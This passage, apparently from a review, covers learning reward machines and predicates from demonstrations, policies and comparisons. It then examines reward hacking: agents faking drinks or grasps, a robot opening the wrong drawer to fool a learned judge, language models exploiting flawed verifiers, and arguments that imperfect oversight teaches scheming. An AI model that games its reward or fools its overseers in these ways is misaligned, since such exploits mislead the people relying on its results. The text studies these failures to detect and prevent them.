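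These methods address the claim about temporal structure but not the rest of the argument by Arnold and colleagues, who also want a system to give reasons for its actions, say what it would have done in other circumstances, and let people correct its principles. An inferred formula helps with correction, because a person can read it and delete a mistaken clause. But it doesn't help when the demonstrators themselves behave badly. If they were shoplifters, these methods would infer that the task is to leave the shop with a trinket, whether or not one has paid.

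### Recovering a machine from a policy

A complete policy shows what people would have done in other circumstances, which a handful of demonstrations rarely reveals. Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner knows the agent's history policy, which gives the probability of each action given the current state and the sequence of states that led to it. They also assume that this policy is optimal for some reward machine, with a bonus for randomness that makes the optimal policy unique. The learner can't observe the propositions, machine states or rewards.

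The learner looks for pairs of histories that end in the same environment state but after which the agent behaves differently. The agent chooses its actions based only on the environment's state and the machine's state, so the machine must be in different states after the two histories. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example, although neither history is a failure.

Suppose the agent in the kitchen gets its reward at the door if it has drunk, and the state separately records whether it has just swallowed. An agent at the counter with an empty cup is more likely to fill it if it hasn't drunk, and to leave if it has. A one-state machine predicts the same behaviour in both cases, so this difference rules out "anything goes". The policy also has the agent try again after pouring its water away, so pouring can't have the same effect on the machine as drinking.

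A satisfiability solver then searches jointly for a labelling function and a set of transitions. The labelling function assigns one symbol to each environment state, and every negative example must end in two different machine states. A separate method from earlier work supplies the rewards.

The earlier limit of |S|u² states, for |S| environment states and at most u machine states, comes from running the true machine and a proposed machine side by side on the same history. At each step, the environment state and the two machine states form one of at most |S| × u × u combinations. A history longer than the limit must repeat a combination, and removing everything between the two occurrences leaves the final combination unchanged. So if a pair of longer histories refutes the proposed machine, a pair within the limit refutes it too.

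Even unlimited observation can't always identify a single machine. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies behave identically after every history. Renaming the machine states or symbols, or adding a shaping reward, doesn't change this behaviour. The solver can therefore find that one state of the kitchen has its own symbol, but a person has to recognize that the symbol stands for swallowing.

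The experiments used a four-by-four grid on which the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. In one task, it repeatedly carries goods from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. In the other, it patrols four rooms in a fixed order. With histories of up to nine states, the solver found 12 solutions for the delivery task and 36 for the patrol. All of them were the true machine under different names. The method also grouped the cells correctly when the rooms had irregular shapes.

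Nine states is far below the guaranteed limit. The patrol machine has four states, so even the tightest bound gives a limit of 16 × 4² = 256. The researchers could tell nine was enough because they knew the right answer, but a designer without it would need another reason to stop.

Longer histories quickly become impractical. At nine states, the patrol task had 382,000 histories and 414 million negative examples, of which the solver used a sample. The active version begins with shorter histories and keeps a set of machines that fit them. It then looks for pairs of longer histories for which about half of these machines end in the same state after both histories and the rest end in different states. If the agent's behaviour differs after the two histories, the machines that end in the same state are wrong.

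| Patrol task | All histories | Active version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 states | 13 states |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for them | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The active version reached the correct set of solutions in 29 of 30 runs when it compared 200 candidates at a time, and in 25 of 30 when it compared 100. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates. On the delivery task, the active version succeeded in all 15 runs with 100 candidates, while random choice made no useful progress.

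Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation rather than a finished tool. It shows what can be learned in principle from a history policy, under the very strong assumption that the learner knows that policy. Recordings provide only samples from it, and estimating the action probabilities after each of 382,000 histories would take an enormous number of rollouts. Sampling error could also make two identical probabilities look different, and each such mistake would force the learner to separate two histories that belong together. An earlier method by Shehab and colleagues, which needs a known labelling function, can work from estimated policies, and they suggest extending it to this setting.

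### Learning from comparisons

People can also compare traces. Hsiung and colleagues' REMAP algorithm adapts L* to a teacher who says which of two traces is better, or that they are equally good. The teacher still answers equivalence queries.

L* fills a table with the labels of traces. REMAP isn't given the labels, so it fills the table with variables and records what the teacher's comparisons imply about them. Suppose the teacher's specification is "has drunk exactly once", and d and n again stand for steps with and without a drink. The teacher prefers d to the empty trace, so the variable for d is larger. The teacher considers n, dd and the empty trace equally good, so they share one variable. REMAP can then build a machine as L* does, with variables as outputs, and a constraint solver finds values for them. The first strict preference rules out the specification "anything goes", which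 gives both traces the same value.

If the only possible values are 0 and 1, one strict preference fixes both. With more values, comparisons determine only the order. For example, they can show that two drinks are better than one, but not whether the rewards are 1 and 2 or 1 and 10. REMAP gets the values from its equivalence queries, where the teacher returns the correct value with each counterexample, so it doesn't learn from preferences alone.

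Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher is consistent. For a machine with n states and k possible outputs, REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. The number of comparisons is on the order of mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. In the experiments, REMAP used about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons for a table with N different traces. For 1,000 traces this is about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would need 1,000 labels.

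As with L*, the teacher can test random traces instead of answering equivalence queries exactly. If it tests enough traces at each query, the final machine is probably approximately correct. For an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the first query needs 74 traces and the fifth needs 130, because the chance of missing an error accumulates over repeated queries.

The tests covered 14 tasks from the office and craft worlds, with 100 runs of the random-testing version for each. As the number of test traces per query increased, the share of runs that found the correct machine approached 100 percent, and policies trained on the learned machines came to perform as well as those trained on the true ones. The teacher was a program that had the true machine and never made a mistake. Real people would sometimes contradict themselves, a problem that REMAP can't handle and leaves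 to future work.

Hsiung and colleagues justify using comparisons by citing evidence that people are better at comparing behaviour than at giving it exact numerical scores. This argument is weaker for a history predicate than for a graded reward, because the alternative to comparing is a yes or no answer rather than a score. Asking which rollout is better may also bring in preferences unrelated to the predicate. If two agents both drank, a person may prefer the one that spilled less, and REMAP would then try to learn a machine that takes spills into account. To learn "has drunk", the designer would have to tell people to treat those two rollouts as equal, and it may be simpler to ask whether each agent drank.

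## What a learned predicate tracks when an agent optimises it

A learning method turns people's labels, comparisons or demonstrations into a function that matches their judgements on a limited set of rollouts. An agent that trains on this function will soon produce rollouts outside that set.

### Three readings of the same labels

Suppose labellers watch 1,000 kitchen recordings. In each one, the agent either drinks from a cup in plain view or never lifts a cup at all. The labellers make no mistakes, so three predicates fit all 1,000 labels:

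- the agent drank;
- the agent raised a cup to its mouth;
- the agent looked to the labeller as if it drank.

The labels fit all three equally well. A network trained on these recordings may therefore compute any of them, or some blend, and its accuracy on the recordings is 100 percent in every case.

The difference appears when the agent has one more action, which is to raise an empty cup to its mouth. The cup is opaque and sometimes starts full, so a labeller can't see whether it has anything in it. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the door if the learned predicate is true, and γ is 0.9. In an episode that starts with an empty cup, the three predicates give these values:

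| Behaviour | Drank | Raised a cup | Looked as if it drank | Return if the verdict is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fills the cup, drinks, leaves | true | true | true | 0.81 |
| raises the empty cup, leaves | false | true | true | 0.9 |
| fills the cup, drinks with its back to the camera, leaves | true | true | false | 0.81 |

An agent trained on "drank" fills the cup and drinks. Under either of the other two predicates, its best plan is to raise the empty cup, because that saves a step.

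The third predicate also has an advantage over the other two because labels record what the labeller believed. When a labeller is wrong, the label still fits "looked as if it drank" but does not fit "drank".

### The effect of search

Suppose a classifier wrongly returns true for 1 percent of the behaviours that involve no drink. A tester who samples 500 of these behaviours will find about five mistakes and may consider the classifier good enough. An agent that independently tries 500 of them has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that the classifier wrongly accepts. If that behaviour takes fewer steps than drinking, it has a higher return, and training makes it more common. Even if only half of the wrongly accepted behaviours are quicker than drinking, the agent has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) of finding a quicker one.

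*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and makes the same distinction between uses of a score. Errors average out when a score only sorts existing recordings, but when an agent trains on the score, one rare region of wrong scores can make it unusable.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make an error harder or easier to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a false positive does no harm if the agent never produces the behaviour that triggers it. But the trigger can be as simple as an empty answer. In one study that the review covers, a language model training on maths problems began producing wrong answers that its judge accepted, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. Empty answers made up 88 percent of the false positives.

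An error is easier to exploit when the same behaviour triggers it everywhere. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each of 64 prompts. The experiments varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate. The model exploited the error more when more prompts shared it, at every learning rate for which training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. By the same reasoning, a pose that fools the classifier in every kitchen is more dangerous than a different flaw in each kitchen, because practice in one kitchen makes the agent more likely to use the pose in the others.

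More search can also make behaviour worse when the score is faulty. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate N candidate actions and carry out the one a verifier scores highest. When the verifier's output was noisy, one robot completed a soda handover in 50 percent of trials at N = 5 but in 10 percent at N = 75. This task was chosen because it shows the effect strongly. With a perfect verifier, a larger N raised safe completion across all 60 cases from 43.8 to 49.8 percent.

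### Agents that satisfied the judge

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an early case from work around 2017 by Paul Christiano and others on learning rewards from human judgements. An agent that should have grabbed an object instead placed its hand so that it looked to a non-expert as if it was holding the object. The agent had learned to satisfy the predicate "looked to the labeller as if it grasped". A more accurate model of the labellers' opinions would have rewarded the same behaviour.

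More recent experiments measure how often this happens. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a rollout. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2 percent of episodes, and in 14.1 percent it failed but opened the drawer above. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

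| Source of reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row shows that training didn't have to increase wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, these failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, and to 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's record.

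Two common checks would have missed the problem. The robot's success rate rose, and Robometer looked accurate on the untrained robot's rollouts, where it ranked a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. But most of those failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

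Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes grew. Many training methods penalize an agent for moving too far from its initial policy. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the initial probability of each rollout by e^(r/β), where r is the rollout's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an agent in the kitchen initially drinks in 20 percent of episodes, raises an empty cup in 15 percent and does neither in 65 percent. The classifier scores the first two at 0.9 and the third at 0.1. With β at 0.5, the new shares are 42, 31 and 27 percent. The shares with a drink and with a raised empty cup have both roughly doubled, so a designer who monitored only the drinks would conclude that training was going well.

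In general, an outcome becomes more common if its score is higher than the average score of the outcomes it competes with. The team used this rule to predict results before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. They flagged one of three arrangements as vulnerable. Training raised the share of episodes with a wrong stack from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

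They also found a fix for this kind of error. The simulator re-renders each rollout with every object that the instruction doesn't mention returned to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have opened nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix wouldn't catch a fake drink, because the agent uses the same cup for fake and real drinks.

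In text-based tasks, researchers can sometimes compute the true reward exactly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The true score depended on whether the explanation cited all the facts that determined the decision and no others. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant facts didn't lower the score. After 150 steps of training with that verifier, its average score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight facts when three were enough. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

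The harm depended on the kind of error. A verifier that checked only whether the model named the right decision soon gave full marks to everything, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. In the same experiments, a language-model judge did no measurable harm. The flaw that allowed irrelevant facts reduced the true score in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the reduction varied. All of these results come from small models and one training method.

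*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also found that the outcome depends on how common exploits are in the initial policy's answers. When they were common, the verifier's acceptance rate rose while correctness fell. When they were rare, both rose throughout the recorded training.

Exploitation can grow as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fairly weak model checked medical answers against lists of criteria. A panel of reference judges then reviewed the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. The panel rejected about 39 percent of these new credits early in training and about 64 percent by the end. The figures were similar for policies of three sizes.

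According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models used as rewards on robot video mostly failed because robots found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave credit for being close to the goal. These errors would also affect a drinking classifier, because a swallow is brief and a raised cup is close to the goal.

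### Rewards computed from observations

Everitt and Hutter give a general reason for these failures. A real reward function can use only observations of the environment's state, such as camera images, whereas the usual model treats reward as a function of the state itself. If o(h) is the sequence of observations that a history h produces, the kitchen classifier computes f̂(o(h)), but the designer wants f(h). The agent can make the classifier return true by drinking, or by producing the observations that usually accompany drinking.

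Their examples are mostly hypothetical. A cleaning robot that must not see any dirt points its sensors at the clean parts of a room, and a factory robot puts up coloured tape so that its reward function registers the task as finished. They also propose having the agent simulate possible futures and score them with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to overwrite the reward or the program that computes it. The agent can still benefit from manipulating what its cameras record, because the reward function takes those observations as input. For example, it has no reason to edit the stored verdict "has drunk", but it still has a reason to raise the empty cup.

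Everitt and Hutter give the best reply in their own report. People can keep correcting the reward function while the agent acts, so a trick stops working once they notice it. They can also provide what Everitt and Hutter call decoupled data, which are judgements about situations other than the one the agent is in. An agent that controls the camera today can't use it to change labels that people gave yesterday in a different kitchen. Everitt and Hutter cite a theorem that sufficiently rich data of this kind can identify the true goal even if some of the data are corrupt. They add that a determined agent might still gain in the long run by feeding the learner corrupt data, and that nobody has worked out exactly how much data would prevent this.

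The incentive to fake drinking also disappears if faking reduces the agent's return more than drinking does. If a convincing fake took three steps before the walk to the door, it would be worth 0.9³ = 0.729, and the agent would do better to drink. A designer who can't make a classifier impossible to fool may still be able to ensure that fooling it earns a lower return than doing the task.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

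The Alignment Research Center posed a harder version of the problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. People see the vault only through a camera, and a thief could put a fake picture in front of the lens. The system predicts future camera images so well that it may internally represent whether the diamond is still there. The task is to train a "reporter", a second model that reads this representation and answers people's questions truthfully.

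People can label only the cases they understand. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the system represents gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would say after looking at the picture. In the kitchen example, the first reporter corresponds to "drank" and the second to "looked to the labeller as if it drank". More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two, and any mistakes in the labels favour the second. The organization considered many training strategies, such as penalties on complicated reporters, and described how each might fail.

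The strongest reply is that the organization set itself a worst-case standard, so showing that a failure is possible doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to it. A reporter that imitates people needs a model of how they see and reason, including their mistakes. Direct translation may be simpler to learn than imitation if the system already represents the fact. Whether it is simpler probably depends on how closely the system's internal concepts match human ones.

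The approach also assumes that the system represents the fact somewhere. A model trained only to predict what comes next in the four-state kitchen would not need to store information about the drink, so no reporter could recover it.

### Rewards that depend only on outward behaviour

Byrnes (2025) discusses what the agent comes to want in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A history contains states and actions but not the agent's internal computations, so every reward computed from a history predicate is behaviorist.

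Byrnes starts from the fact that no overseer catches every violation. If an agent sometimes breaks a rule unnoticed, its rewards are consistent with "follow the rule unless nobody will notice" but not always with "follow the rule". Punishing the violations that people catch teaches the agent which violations get caught. He expects an advanced agent to generalize from small unnoticed shortcuts to looking for large ones while appearing cooperative, which he calls scheming. He thinks using a classifier trained on human labels would probably be worse than relying on human observers alone, because such classifiers often give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

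One commenter on the essay replies that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, which is still demanding but much easier than being perfect. In the kitchen example, an agent whose rare fakes usually get no reward would learn to drink. Another commenter points out that a reward based on the agent's internal computations would also have errors, which the agent could learn to exploit. Byrnes partly agrees, saying that the argument applies to some rewards of that kind.

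The argument that an imperfect reward gives an agent an incentive to fake success is sound, and this happened in the drawer experiment. The further claim that agents will scheme is a prediction about agents that plan far ahead, which Byrnes mostly describes as a type of AI that nobody has invented yet. A small network that has learned to raise an empty cup is not evidence for or against that prediction.

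### Adding the agent's own rollouts

One remedy is to add the agent's new rollouts to the training data as the agent learns. The version that takes the least work avoids labelling by treating all of them as negatives. With cross-entropy loss, the ideal output for any kind of rollout is then the share of positives among the training examples of that kind.

Suppose 980 of 1,000 labelled positives are real drinks and 20 are fakes that fooled the labellers. The agent adds 1,000 rollouts as negatives, 990 of them real drinks and 10 fakes. A real drink now scores 980/1,970, or about 0.50, and a fake scores 20/30, or about 0.67. The agent gains by faking more often, which adds more fakes to the negatives and lowers the score for a fake. The scores become equal when 2 percent of the agent's rollouts are fakes, the same share as in the labelled positives. The method therefore removes any trick that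 never appears among the positives, but it preserves the labellers' mistakes. It also counts the agent's real drinks as negatives, so even a perfect agent's score falls to 0.5.

If people label the new rollouts instead, real drinks keep their high score. But if the agent fakes a drink in 1 percent of episodes, people must watch about 300 random rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fake, and they must also recognize it. Wan and colleagues point out that a single correction stops working after the next round of training, which moves the agent towards its verifier's remaining errors.

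Sometimes a single correction stops a particular exploit. *Gaia2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong results. The team added a general check on output style, and the exploit stopped.

### Labelling where candidates disagree

One correct label can show whether the intended predicate is "drank" or "raised a cup to its mouth" if a program picks a rollout on which the two differ, such as one where the agent raises an empty cup.

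Choosing which rollouts to label can't directly separate "drank" from "looked to the labeller as if it drank", because the label always agrees with the second. The designer needs evidence that the labeller normally lacks, such as the weight of the cup before and after. The designer can instead stage fake drinks, where the truth is known in advance, but these cover only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

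Designers can also look for disagreements before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers on generated answers and flags any answer that a verifier accepts but a stricter one rejects. It cautions that finding no false positives among the generated cases doesn't mean the verifier has none.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that ignored irrelevant facts preferred the worse one 21 percent of the time. This measure, together with whether the verifier scored too high or too low on average, helped predict which kind of damage training would do. But they knew the right answers exactly, which few designers do. Luo and colleagues' rule correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies. It requires only rollouts from the untrained agent, but someone must already have identified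 "opened the wrong drawer" as an outcome to look for.

### Keeping a distribution over predicates

A designer can also keep several predicates, assign each a probability, and reward the agent with the total probability of the predicates its history satisfies. Suppose "drank" has probability 0.9, "looked as if it drank" has probability 0.1, and the discount factor is also 0.9. Filling the cup, drinking and leaving satisfies both predicates, so its reward of 1, discounted twice, is worth 0.81. Raising the empty cup satisfies only the second, so its reward of 0.1, discounted once, is worth 0.09. The agent therefore drinks.

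But a single labelling mistake can shift these probabilities enough to change the best policy. Suppose the designer assumes that 1 percent of labels are wrong at random, and one fake in the data is mislabelled "drank". That label has a probability of 0.99 under "looked as if it drank" and 0.01 under "drank", so it multiplies the odds of the wrong predicate by 99, raising its probability from 0.1 to about 0.92. Raising the empty cup is now worth 0.825, and the agent stops drinking.

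A more cautious rule gives a reward only if every predicate with a probability of at least 1 percent returns true. This rule still works after the first mistake, because "drank" still has a probability of about 8 percent. After a second mistake of the same kind, its probability falls below 0.1 percent, so the rule no longer covers it.

Caution can also rule out acceptable behaviour. An agent that drinks through a straw has drunk, but some of the candidate predicates may exclude it. Byrnes similarly objects that penalties for unfamiliar behaviour would stop an agent from finding new solutions. A commenter on his essay answers that the penalty should depend on uncertainty and shrink as the agent cautiously gathers information. This helps if further observation can settle whether drinking through a straw counts, but not if the correct predicate was never among the candidates or if all of them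 rely on the same misleading camera.

Designers can also reserve some predicates for testing. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the agent before and after training with both the verifier used in training and a panel of other verifiers. If the training verifier's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.06, only a fifth of the gain shows up in the panel's score. The test can reveal that the agent has exploited the training verifier's errors, but only errors that the panel doesn't share.

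### Inspecting a learned automaton

An automaton has the advantage that a person can read it. Before any agent trains on it, a reader could notice that it accepts only an odd number of drinks, or that pouring leads to its accepting state. Both are faults in g, the function from traces to true or false.

A designer can't find a fault in the labelling function by reading the automaton. Suppose a machine moves from "has not drunk" to "has drunk" on the proposition *drink*, and the detector for *drink* responds to any cup near the mouth. The machine's diagram is the one the designer wanted, but the predicate it computes is "has raised a cup to its mouth". The name *drink* may even make the designer overconfident. Wan and colleagues make the same point about formal specifications in robotics, which offer strong guarantees only if the state estimates are accurate.

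The automaton still makes such a fault easier to find. The designer can see that the whole verdict depends on one detector, and can test that detector on near misses such as empty cups, spat-out sips and cups held against the cheek. The automaton also records the step on which it changed state, so a person checking a rewarded rollout of 100 steps can look at that step and the few around it. A classifier for whole rollouts may not identify such a step, and earlier experiments showed that a network can predict totals well while being wrong about which steps mattered. But looking at the right step won't settle whether the agent swallowed if the camera can't show it.

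### Stopping once the predicate is true

If an episode ends as soon as the learned predicate returns true, the agent can't spend further steps on ever stranger behaviour to push the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.99. But it can still choose the easiest way to make the predicate return true, and discounting favours faking a drink over actually drinking if faking is quicker.

Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, and rewards progress minus a penalty for each step. On a set of drawer rollouts from Luo and colleagues' experiments, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89 percent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 percent of the successes. Training with the recipe increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points, about as much as training on Robometer's success estimate alone, and increased successes by only 5.7 points.

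A designer can also stop training before the agent finds the classifier's errors. In the experiments with lists of criteria, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200, while the one trained with a stronger verifier kept improving until the end. To stop at the right step, the designer needs an evaluation that is more reliable than the training verifier. If the designer can run that evaluation often, it might be better to use it as the reward.

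In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes discusses stopping the process by which rewards shape an agent's desires. He thinks this can help against exploitation, but stopping after a fixed time is too crude. The agent's desires then depend on what it happened to learn first and how it extends that to new situations. If the process stopped early, a kitchen agent might not have learned to fake a drink, but it might have learned only to visit the tap and then walk to the door.
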